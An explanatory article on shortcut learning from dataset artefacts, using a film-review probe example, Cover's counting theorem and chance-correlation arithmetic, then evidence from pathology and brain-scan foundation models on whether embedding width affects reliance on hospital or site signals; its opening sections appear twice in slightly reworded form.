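# Shortcut learning from dataset artefacts in large representations, and the role of representation size

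## What a shortcut is, and four meanings of representation size

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a classifier gets the right answers on its training data by using a feature other than the one its makers intended. It then does well on new data from the same source but badly on data from elsewhere. For example, one classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but its accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, it could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from that. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases and treats them as one phenomenon.

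The metal token is a *dataset artefact*, a property that correlates with the label in one dataset because of how that dataset was assembled. The disease is the *intended concept*, the property the labels are meant to mark.

Many classifiers are now trained on a *representation* (also called an embedding, or activations) instead of raw pixels or words. A representation is the list of numbers that an already trained network produces for an input. It often contains thousands of numbers, while there may be only a few hundred labelled examples to train the classifier on. Having so many numbers per example could make shortcuts easier to learn, but experiments disagree on whether a smaller representation is safer, partly because "smaller" can mean at least four things.

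### Two hundred film reviews

Suppose someone wants to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and has 200 labelled examples. A language model processes each review, and its final activations form a list of 4,096 numbers. A *probe*, which is a small classifier trained on the fixed representation of a larger network, takes this list as input. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "favourable" if the total is above zero. It therefore has 4,097 adjustable parameters, which must be set using 200 examples.

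Suppose that all the favourable reviews came from a website whose software puts a full stop at the end of every text, and all the unfavourable ones from a website that removes it. The intended concept is the reviewer's opinion, and the final full stop is an artefact. The 4,096 numbers very likely encode both. A probe that uses only the full stop classifies all 200 reviews correctly, and would do the same for the next 10,000 from these two websites. But it would label every newspaper review favourable, because they all end in a full stop.

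Further reviews from the two websites are *in-distribution* data, meaning they are drawn in the same way as the training data, while the newspaper reviews are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data. In research on shortcuts, experimenters usually introduce this difference deliberately by choosing or building test data in which the artefact is absent or predicts the wrong label.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution tests but fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position,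 so it classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed.

Which of the three rules is right depends on what people want. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, builds this into its definition of a spurious correlation, which is a correlation between the label and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds tend to have water behind them) from those that enter through the sampling, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. The full stop in the film reviews also entered through the sampling.

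*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more strictly, as one that adds information about the target beyond the core feature during training but not once the system is in use. This definition is precise, but it excludes the film-review example. If opinion settles the label in all 200 cases, the full stop adds no information, yet a probe may read only the full stop. The survey stresses that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, which seems right. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal definition. Geirhos and colleagues' looser wording covers both features that add information during training and those that don't.

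### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two properties to explain whether a model learns to rely on an artefact or a concept when both correlate with the label. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

To vary predictivity and availability separately, they generated artificial data from two hidden features, a core one whose sign matched the label 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that matched it at most that often. They mixed both into inputs of 100 numbers, multiplying the shortcut by a chosen factor to make it more available. After training networks on 3,200 examples, they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data. When the two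 features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times, the networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, even though it matched the label only 85 percent of the time. This over-reliance was greater in deeper networks. The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where availability was the number of pixels each shape covered.

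Linear models were close to unbiased in these experiments, and Hermann and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, availability has no such effect in linear networks. Most probes are linear, but I would not rely on these results to rule out the bias in probes, for three reasons.

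## What a shortcut is, and four meanings of representation size

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a classifier gets the right answers on its training data by using a feature other than the one its makers intended. The classifier then does well on more data from the same source but badly on data from elsewhere. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but its accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, it could guess the diagnosis fairly well from that. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collect many such cases and treat them as one phenomenon.

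The metal token is a *dataset artefact*, a property that correlates with the label in one dataset because of how the makers assembled that dataset. The disease is the *intended concept*, the property the makers want the labels to mark.

Many classifiers take as input a *representation* (also called an "embedding" or "activations") rather than raw pixels or words. A representation is the list of numbers by which an already trained network describes an input. It often contains thousands of numbers, while the people building the classifier may have only a few hundred labelled examples. Having so many numbers available could make shortcuts easier to learn. Experiments disagree on whether a smaller representation is safer, partly because "smaller" can mean at least four things.

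### Two hundred film reviews

Suppose someone has 200 labelled film reviews and wants to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A language model processes each review, and its final activations give a list of 4,096 numbers. A *probe*, a small classifier that learns from the fixed representation of a larger network, takes this list as input. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and labels the review favourable if the total is above zero. The probe therefore has 4,097 adjustable values and 200 examples to learn them from.

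Now suppose all the favourable reviews came from a website whose software puts a full stop at the end of every text, and all the unfavourable ones from a website that removes it. The intended concept is the reviewer's opinion, and the final full stop is an artefact. The 4,096 numbers very likely encode both. A probe that uses only the full stop classifies all 200 reviews correctly, and would do the same for the next 10,000 from those websites. But it would label every newspaper review "favourable", because they all end in a full stop.

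Further reviews from the two websites are *in-distribution* data, meaning they are drawn in the same way as the training data, while the newspaper reviews are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data. Researchers who study shortcuts usually create this difference deliberately, by choosing or building test data in which the artefact is absent or suggests the wrong label.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution tests but fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network used position, so it classified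 new pictures with the same layout very well but performed at chance when the layout changed.

Which of these rules is right depends on what people want. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation with the label as spurious if it involves a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut as what appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds really do tend to have water behind them) from those that enter through sampling, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. The full stop in the film reviews also comes from sampling.

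*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature is spurious if it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such extra information once the system is in use. This is precise, but it excludes the film-review example. If opinion determines the label in all 200 cases, the full stop adds no information, yet a probe may still rely on the full stop alone. Under the survey's definition, even a perfect correlation can be spurious, which seems right. The field still has no agreed formal definition (*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, 2026). Geirhos and colleagues' looser wording covers both features that add information during training and features that don't.

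### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two properties to explain which feature a model comes to rely on when an artefact and a concept both correlate with the label. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

To vary predictivity and availability separately, they generated artificial data from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature's sign matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut's matched it at most that often. They mixed both into inputs of 100 numbers, multiplying the shortcut by a chosen factor to make it more available. After training on 3,200 examples, they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier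 for the same data. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times, they over-relied on it even though it matched the label only 85 percent of the time, and deeper networks did so more. The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where availability was the number of pixels each shape covered.

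Linear models were close to unbiased in these experiments, and Hermann and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that availability does not bias a linear network towards either feature. This result is relevant to most probes, which are linear, but the proof assumes that examples of the same class hardly vary. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) dropped that assumption and analysed linear networks on data in which most examples carry the shortcut and a few are *conflicting examples*, where the shortcut points to the wrong label. The trained network's output favoured the majority's feature, and this bias disappeared only when the variation within each group was very small.

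With only 200 labels for 4,096 numbers, the training examples don't determine the probe's weights, so a feature's scale affects how much the probe relies on it. Suppose one number is +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, and another is +3 for reviews that end in a full stop and −3 for those that don't. In the training reviews, the two always have the same sign. To output +1 for favourable reviews, the probe needs weights *a* and *b* with *a* + 3*b* = 1, and infinitely many pairs satisfy this. Standard training penalizes large weights, so it ends up close to the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. The full stop then supplies nine tenths of the score. An unfavourable review that ends in a full stop scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, and the probe calls it favourable. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the two features often disagreed, so the examples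 determined the weights, and tripling a feature would only have cut its weight to a third, leaving its contribution to the score unchanged.

There is some reason to expect artefacts to be represented at a larger scale than the features a model is meant to learn. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features at once, an easy one (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd). The networks reached perfect accuracy on both with held-out data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the two directions of greatest variance reflected almost only the easy feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. Punctuation is presumably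 easier to compute than opinion, so it may also account for more of the variance, but language models are very different from these small networks.

### Four things that "size" can mean

The plainest measure of a representation's size is its *width*, the count of numbers in the list. For the film reviews that is 4,096.

An experimenter can also leave the list of numbers unchanged and limit the *usable directions*, which are weighted sums of those numbers. For example, a rule might allow the probe to read only ten such sums. The outcome then depends on who chooses the ten and how. If they are chosen by variance, Lampinen and colleagues' result suggests that easy features will be included first.

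*Information*, measured in bits, is how much the representation reveals about the input. Adding random noise to each of the 4,096 numbers reduces it while the width stays the same. Copying every number doubles the width and adds no information. Recording whether the text ends in a full stop takes only one bit, so a limit on information must be very tight to guarantee that the artefact is excluded, and a limit that tight may well exclude the opinion too.

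The last meaning is the *size of the network that produces the representation*. A larger language model usually produces a longer list, but it also computes different things. It might make opinion easier to extract from the list, so that the concept's availability increases along with the width.

Experiments on shortcuts vary different kinds of representation size. Some researchers widen image representations, some restrict a probe to a few directions, some limit the information that reaches the classifier, and some compare large networks with small or pruned ones. Much of the apparent conflict between results arises because a finding about one kind of size may not hold for another.

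### Why width matters when labels are few

There are 2ⁿ ways to assign binary labels to *n* examples. If each example is described by *d* numbers, Thomas Cover's 1965 function-counting theorem gives the exact number of these labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce without error. The theorem applies when the points are in general position, meaning they have no special alignments (in a plane, no three lie on one line).

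Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one point at a time. Some of the labellings that worked for the old points come from a dividing plane that can pass exactly through the new point. Each of those becomes two labellings, because a tiny nudge of the plane puts the new point on either side. Every other labelling stays single. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one adjustable weight, so with *N* weights the count obeys C(*n* + 1, *N*) = C(*n*, *N*) + C(*n*, *N* − 1). A linear classifier with a constant term has *N* = *d* + 1 weights, and working the recursion through gives

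C(*n*, *d* + 1) = 2 × [(*n* − 1 choose 0) + (*n* − 1 choose 1) + … + (*n* − 1 choose *d*)].

The classifier can fit all 2ⁿ labellings when *n* is at most *d* + 1, and exactly half of them when *n* = 2(*d* + 1). In a plane, it can fit all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four points.

For the film reviews, *n* = 200 is far below *d* + 1 = 4,097, so the probe can fit any labels, including ones assigned by coin flips. This holds for up to 4,097 reviews, and the half-way point is 8,194. If the representation had only 16 numbers, the half-way point would be 34 reviews, and a linear probe could fit only about 2 in 10³⁷ of the possible labellings of 200 reviews. A perfect training score would then show that the labels line up with something in the representation, which it doesn't show with 4,096 numbers.

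The wide probe may do well or badly on new reviews, even if it fits the training reviews perfectly. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) called a new point ambiguous if two planes that both separate the training examples perfectly can put it in different classes. With fewer examples than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous, so the training data alone never determine its class. But Cover was counting random labellings, and he expressly set aside two tendencies that help in practice. Examples of the same category tend to cluster, and training procedures tend to put the plane midway between the clusters. How well the probe generalizes therefore depends on how the representation lays out its features and which plane training picks.

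Width also raises the odds of coincidence. Over *n* examples, the correlation between the label and a number that has nothing to do with it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.07 for 200 reviews. Among *d* such numbers, the largest correlation will be roughly

√(2 ln *d* / *n*).

For *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 200, the formula gives 0.29, and for *d* = 16 it gives 0.17. It keeps only the leading term; the fuller distribution in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives typical values of about 0.27 and 0.14. Either way, making the representation 256 times wider less than doubles the largest chance correlation. The calculation assumes that the features are independent, which activations are not. However, strong correlation among half the features did not make a large difference in simulations by Fan and colleagues.

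A correlation of 0.29 can match that of a concept the representation records faintly, though not one it records clearly. *Impacts of high dimensionality in finite samples* (2013) proves that, with enough dimensions, some irrelevant variable will correlate more strongly with the outcome than all the true ones.

*Impacts of high dimensionality in finite samples* guarantees this at a width that grows exponentially with the number of examples, so for 200 labels the required width is far above 4,096.

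Probes, however, add many numbers together, and a sum of irrelevant numbers can match the labels by chance much more closely than a single one can. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, simulated 60 examples with 6,400 mutually independent variables. They picked one variable as the target and searched the rest for the best combination of four, which was practically indistinguishable from the target. With 199 irrelevant numbers per review and a constant, a linear formula can match the labels of 200 reviews exactly, which is another way to reach Cover's result.

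### Coincidences fade, artefacts do not

Chance correlations shrink as examples of the same kind accumulate. With 20,000 reviews instead of 200, the largest chance correlation among 4,096 numbers falls from 0.29 to 0.03. The full stop remains as good a predictor as it was, because the two websites still format their texts as before. Fan, Han and Liu compare a chance correlation to two strangers who look alike, and a genuine but unintended one to bumping into an acquaintance, both of which happen easily in a big city. They trace the genuine kind to selection bias, measurement error and omitted variables, and they expect more of it when people pool data from several sources.

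*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports a real case from an audit of 5,000 three-word phrases used to predict the outcomes of UK Employment Tribunal cases. The audit used a language model and flagged 200 of the phrases (4 percent) as revealing the outcome. Two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases, and the list of flagged phrases proved imprecise but good enough to use as a proxy for the shortcuts. More judgments in the same format would contain more of the same phrases.

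An experimenter can check for coincidence by shuffling the labels among the 200 reviews. This breaks every real link between numbers and labels, so any correlations that remain are due to chance. The full stop and the opinion would both correlate with the original labels clearly more strongly than that, but shuffling doesn't show which of them is the artefact.

Nothing else in those 200 reviews separates the artefact from the concept either. When the two agree on every training example, rules based on either one make the same predictions on those examples and have the same training error. This is true whether the representation has 16 numbers or 4,096. A smaller representation can change the outcome only if it happens to drop the artefact or make it harder to read than the concept, and it can just as easily do this to the concept instead. Separating the two requires conflicting examples or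 outside knowledge of what the labels mean.

### What a test set can reveal

The usual safeguard is to hold back part of the data for testing. This exposes coincidences, since a number that matched the labels of 200 reviews by luck will not match those of the next 200. But it cannot expose a shortcut, because the held-back reviews come from the same two websites and the full stop predicts their labels as well as it did in training. A larger test set would only measure the same good score more precisely.

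Suppose instead that the match is imperfect. Of 1,000 test reviews, 950 follow the pattern and 50 conflict with it (25 favourable reviews without a full stop and 25 unfavourable ones with one). A probe that reads only the full stop makes 50 mistakes, an error rate of 5 percent. A probe that reads opinion and gets 8 percent wrong makes 80, so the full-stop probe has the lower average error. *Worst-group error* is the highest error rate in any group when test examples are grouped by both label and artefact, which gives four groups here. It is 100 percent for the full-stop probe, and 8 percent for the opinion probe if that probe's error rate is the same in every group. The measure has two weaknesses. Someone must know the artefact to form the groups, and the groups that matter are often tiny. In a group of 25 reviews, a single mistake changes the error rate by 4 percentage points.

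Hermann and colleagues use a closely related measure, which compares accuracy on images where both features support the same label with accuracy on images where they support opposite labels.

Many probe experiments instead report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold between "yes" and "no". If every score on the newspaper reviews rose by the same amount, accuracy could drop to one half while AUROC stayed the same. Because AUROC is an average over pairs, it can hide a shortcut as easily as average error does. On the 1,000 mixed reviews, the full-stop probe has an AUROC of 0.95. On the newspaper reviews, where every text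 has the full stop, it falls to 0.5, and on the 50 conflicting reviews alone it is 0.

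## Tissue-image embeddings that record the hospital

The pneumonia classifier learned to recognize hospitals from labelled X-ray scans. In microscope images of tissue, the same problem now arises before anyone trains a classifier. The networks that turn these images into embeddings are trained without diagnostic labels, but the embeddings already contain information about which hospital prepared the tissue.

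A pathology laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, stains them and scans them. Software divides each scan into small square tiles, and a *pathology foundation model*, a large network that has learned from tissue images, turns each tile into an embedding. The training collections range from thousands to millions of slides, and the largest networks have about a billion parameters, according to *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) compares 20 models whose embeddings contain between 384 and 4,608 numbers.

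To detect a particular cancer or mutation, people usually leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier on its output, and they may have very few labelled patients. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* tests 19 models this way, on tasks that include some with as few as ten cases in a category. Its training data come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with slides from more than 140 institutions.

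Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. In one dataset of lymph-node tissue, tiles from one Dutch hospital are visibly more purple than tiles from another. A network trained to capture recurring structure in images can encode this colour difference, because nothing in its training marks the colour as irrelevant.

### The robustness index

To find out whether embeddings reflect disease more than hospital, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at which tiles the models place close together. They took 2,000 tiles from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and computed embeddings with ten foundation models. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings. They then counted, over the whole dataset, how many of these neighbours had the same cancer type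 as the tile and how many came from the same centre. The *robustness index* is the ratio of the two counts:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

If an average tile has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 25 from its own centre, the index is 30/25, or 1.2. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Neighbours that share both cancer type and centre count towards both totals, which pulls the ratio towards 1 and makes the models look more alike than they are.

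A linear probe identified the centre from each of the ten models' embeddings with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, but its accuracy on cancer type was only 69 to 83 percent. Even from a 1,280-number version of Virchow2's embedding, it identified the centre 96 percent of the time. The index therefore measures how much the hospital contributes to the distances between tiles, not whether an embedding contains information about the hospital, since all of them do. This is close to what the previous section called availability.

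De Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common label among the tiles closest to it. They did this only for breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre played no role, a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the tile's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest of these neighbours came from the tile's own centre.

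A linear probe also more often misclassified the tiles that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of their centre, although it might have avoided this by giving weight only to directions that carry the cancer type. This suggests that the centre can mislead the probe too, but some of those tiles may just be hard to classify. The test described below, in which the experimenters tie the labels to the hospital, is better evidence.

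Embeddings can record finer artefacts than the hospital, such as the individual slide. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, used nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from one institution. Using embeddings from seven models, they identified a tile's slide with 81 to 90 percent accuracy, against 11 percent by chance. Classifiers graded tissue 20 to 27 percentage points more accurately when their training tiles came from the same slide as the test tiles than when they came from other slides. But HistoEncoder, whose embeddings revealed the slide most clearly, also had the best accuracy on new slides (60 percent). It had trained specifically on prostate tissue, so it may have represented both the artefact and the disease better than the other models. A strong artefact signal alone is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model will be on new data.

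### Labels that go with the hospital

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) expands this work into a larger benchmark, PathoROB, with about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres. It uses a cleaner index, which ignores neighbours that share both the tissue class and the centre, or neither. The index is the fraction of the remaining neighbours that have the same class but come from another centre. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that equal numbers of neighbours share only the class and only the centre, which was a score of 1 on the old scale.

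Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models with more pretraining data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the benchmark's makers work, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

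PathoROB includes an experiment that produces such errors on purpose, and Grisi and colleagues repeated it with their 20 models. They trained linear probes to recognize tissue classes and varied how strongly class correlated with hospital in the training data. They kept the totals for each class and each hospital fixed and changed only how the two were combined. With two classes and two equally represented hospitals, for example, a correlation of 0.5 means that three quarters of the tumour tiles come from one hospital and three quarters of the normal tiles from the other. At a correlation of 1, the hospital determines the label, like the full stop in the film reviews. The test data were balanced, so a probe that had learned only the hospital would score no better than chance.

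How far each probe's accuracy fell can then be compared with the geometry of the embedding it used. For this, Grisi and colleagues devised a new measure, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa). PathoROB's index has a practical weakness that they wanted to avoid. On the lymph-node data, the usual neighbourhood of 11 tiles contained an informative neighbour for only 10 to 46 percent of tiles, depending on the model, and the index silently leaves out the rest. CRoMa instead searches outwards from each tile until it has found five tiles of the same class from other hospitals, at an average distance *s*, and five tiles of another class from the same hospital, at an average distance *h*. The tile's margin is

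CRoMa = (*h* − *s*) / (*h* + *s*).

A positive margin means that tissue class matters more than hospital around that tile. Virchow2's median margin on the lymph-node data was 0.20, so for a typical tile the misleading neighbours were 1.5 times as far away as the helpful ones. Hibou-L's was −0.44, so the helpful neighbours were about 2.6 times as far away as the misleading ones. Every model had some tiles with negative margins.

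Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy when the labels were correlated with the hospital. The rank correlation between margin and resistance to the shortcut was 0.88 on the lymph-node data, 0.93 on four cancer types from TCGA and 0.93 on oesophageal tissue. On data from hospitals absent from training, the correlations were 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77. PathoROB's index predicted the losses about as well, so CRoMa's main advantage is that it scores every tile.

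One version of the experiment resembles the film-review case. Grisi and colleagues used 400 prostate biopsies (360 for training and 40 for validation) and four models that describe a whole slide with a single list of 768 or 1,280 numbers. A linear probe on either width can generally fit any labelling of 360 training examples. Averaged over all strengths of correlation, the probes lost between 6.5 and 24.5 percent of their above-chance accuracy on new biopsies from the same two hospitals. Both extremes came from models with 768 numbers, so width can't explain the gap between them.

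### Does width predict robustness?

The table orders Grisi and colleagues' 20 tile models by width. Both robustness columns are for the lymph-node data, and higher values are better.

| Model | Width | Network size (parameters) | Pretraining slides | PathoROB index | Median CRoMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 4,608 | 1.13 billion | about 177,000 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Midnight-12k | 3,072 | 1.1 billion | 12,000 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
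| Virchow2 | 2,560 | 632 million | 3.1 million | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Virchow | 2,560 | 632 million | 1.5 million | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| MUSK | 2,048 | 307 million | about 33,000 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| H0-mini | 1,536 | 86 million | 6,093 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| H-optimus-1 | 1,536 | 1.1 billion | over 1 million | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1,536 | 1.1 billion | 500,000 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| UNI2-h | 1,536 | 681 million | over 350,000 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
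| Prov-GigaPath | 1,536 | 1.1 billion | 171,000 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| mSTAR | 1,024 | 307 million | 11,765 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| UNI | 1,024 | 307 million | 100,000 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| GPFM | 1,024 | 307 million | 72,280 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Phikon-v2 | 1,024 | 307 million | about 58,000 | 0.02 | −0.21 |
| Hibou-L | 1,024 | 307 million | over 1 million | 0.01 | −0.44 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 768 | 307 million | 100,000 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
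| Hibou-B | 768 | 86 million | over 1 million | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Phikon | 768 | 86 million | 6,000 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| CONCH | 512 | 86 million | 21,400 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Prost40M | 384 | 22 million | 2,000 | 0.02 | −0.32 |

Wider embeddings are, if anything, more robust. The rank correlation between width and median CRoMa is 0.49 on these data, 0.55 on the TCGA data and 0.43 on the oesophageal data. Without CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and MUSK, which learned from captions as well as images, the correlations rise to 0.87, 0.92 and 0.78. One would expect negative correlations if the extra dimensions mainly encoded information about the hospital.

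But this doesn't show that width protects against shortcuts. Nobody designed these 20 models as a test of width, and they also differ in training data, training method and network size. Width and network size have a rank correlation of 0.79 in the table, so their effects are hard to separate. Robustness still varies a lot when width or network size is fixed. The five models with 1,024-number embeddings all have 307 million parameters, and their margins run from −0.44 to 0.02. CONCH matches Virchow2's median with a fifth of the width, perhaps because captions describe tissue and rarely mention the stain. H0-mini, a small network trained to imitate H-optimus-0, has the same embedding width and less than a tenth of the parameters, but its margin is more than three times as large.

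Comparing results from two research teams comes closer to isolating width. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) also computed PathoROB's index, but they added an average over a tile's smaller patches to each model's usual summary of the tile. This made five networks twice as wide as they were in Grisi and colleagues' study. On the oesophageal data, all five scored slightly higher at the greater width, by between 0.007 and 0.039. The scores of Virchow2 and Midnight-12k, which had the extension in both studies, differed between the studies by at most 0.002. Doubling the width therefore did not visibly reduce robustness, although this isn't a clean experiment either, because the teams may have used different neighbourhood sizes and the added numbers are a different kind of summary.

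The evidence on network size is mixed. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best in PathoROB, along with models that learned from text. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology models on eleven realistic image disturbances and found mid-sized models at least as resilient as larger ones. More training data doesn't guarantee a better result either. Hibou-L was trained on over a million slides and has the lowest margin in the table, while Midnight-12k was trained on 12,000 and ranks first on both the TCGA and the oesophageal data. Midnight-12k's training slides all came from TCGA, which probably inflates its lead there, but it still led on the oesophageal data after Grisi and colleagues removed the TCGA cases.

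### Reducing the hospital signal at the same width

Robustness can change a great deal while the embedding width stays the same. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents SPECTRA, which fine-tunes an existing model on a public set of tissue samples. The set contains adjacent slices stained with 13 protocols and each scanned on seven scanners, which gives 91 versions of nearly the same tissue. SPECTRA trains the model to match a tile from one version to the same location among 900 tiles from another. All 900 tiles have the same stain and scanner, so the model has to use the tissue itself to find the match.

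The method trains small added components, with less than 5 percent as many parameters as each network, then merges them into the network, which still produces its original embedding. PathoROB's index rose for all seven models tested, by between 0.048 (Virchow2) and 0.366 (Phikon-v2). Six models started between 0.60 and 0.86 and ended between 0.89 and 0.91, while Phikon-v2 reached 0.84. These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the developers used the same index to decide when to stop training. However, the adjusted models also became better at matching tissue across scanners and stains that they had not seen in training, a task the developers did not use to decide when to stop.

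Filiot and colleagues obtained similar gains with a different method, whose details they had not published as of September 2026. Across ten models, the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. They also clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tiles and compared the clusters with the hospitals and with the presence of cancer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the original clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for cancer, even though none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning data. The method worked less well on the older Phikon, which reached only 0.63.

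Neither method seems to reduce accuracy much, since most scores on ordinary pathology tasks stayed level or improved. The index closely tracks shortcut learning in probes, so probes trained on the adjusted embeddings should rely less on shortcuts when labels correlate with the hospital. Repeating the experiment with deliberately correlated labels before and after fine-tuning would test this directly.

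### Brain scans after reduction to 20 directions

If the hospital dominates the distances between embeddings, keeping only the directions along which the embeddings vary most should preserve information about the hospital. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reduction in brain imaging, in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, which studied two models of brain activity, BrainLM and SwiFT. Before training classifiers, they reduced each embedding to 20 principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, so the classifiers could use only those directions.

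The scanning site was still easy to identify after the reduction. In ADHD-200, a collection of scans from children and adolescents at nine sites, classifiers identified the site with 85 to 94 percent accuracy. They distinguished participants with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls with 65 to 71 percent accuracy, but labelling every participant a control would have been 64 percent accurate. In another collection, which used a standardized scanning protocol to reduce differences between sites, classifiers identified the site with only 44 to 57 percent accuracy.

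Tao and colleagues then made site and diagnosis coincide by taking only controls from one site and only patients from another. Accuracy rose to 100 percent, compared with 61 percent when they included all participants from the same two sites. They did not set out to compare 20 directions with the full embedding, so the reduction may have weakened the site signal somewhat, but 20 directions were clearly enough for a shortcut with perfect accuracy.

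Tao and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes each site's characteristic shift and spread from every number. Afterwards, linear classifiers identified the site from BrainLM's embeddings only 27 to 29 percent of the time, about as often as always guessing the largest site would. A nonlinear classifier was still right 64 percent of the time. The diagnosis accuracy of linear classifiers on SwiFT's embeddings fell by about 10 percentage points, to slightly below what always guessing "control" would achieve, although Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis accuracy as essentially unaffected. Two of the nine sites had supplied only controls, so some of the original accuracy may have come from recognizing the site, but the correction could also have removed real signs of ADHD.

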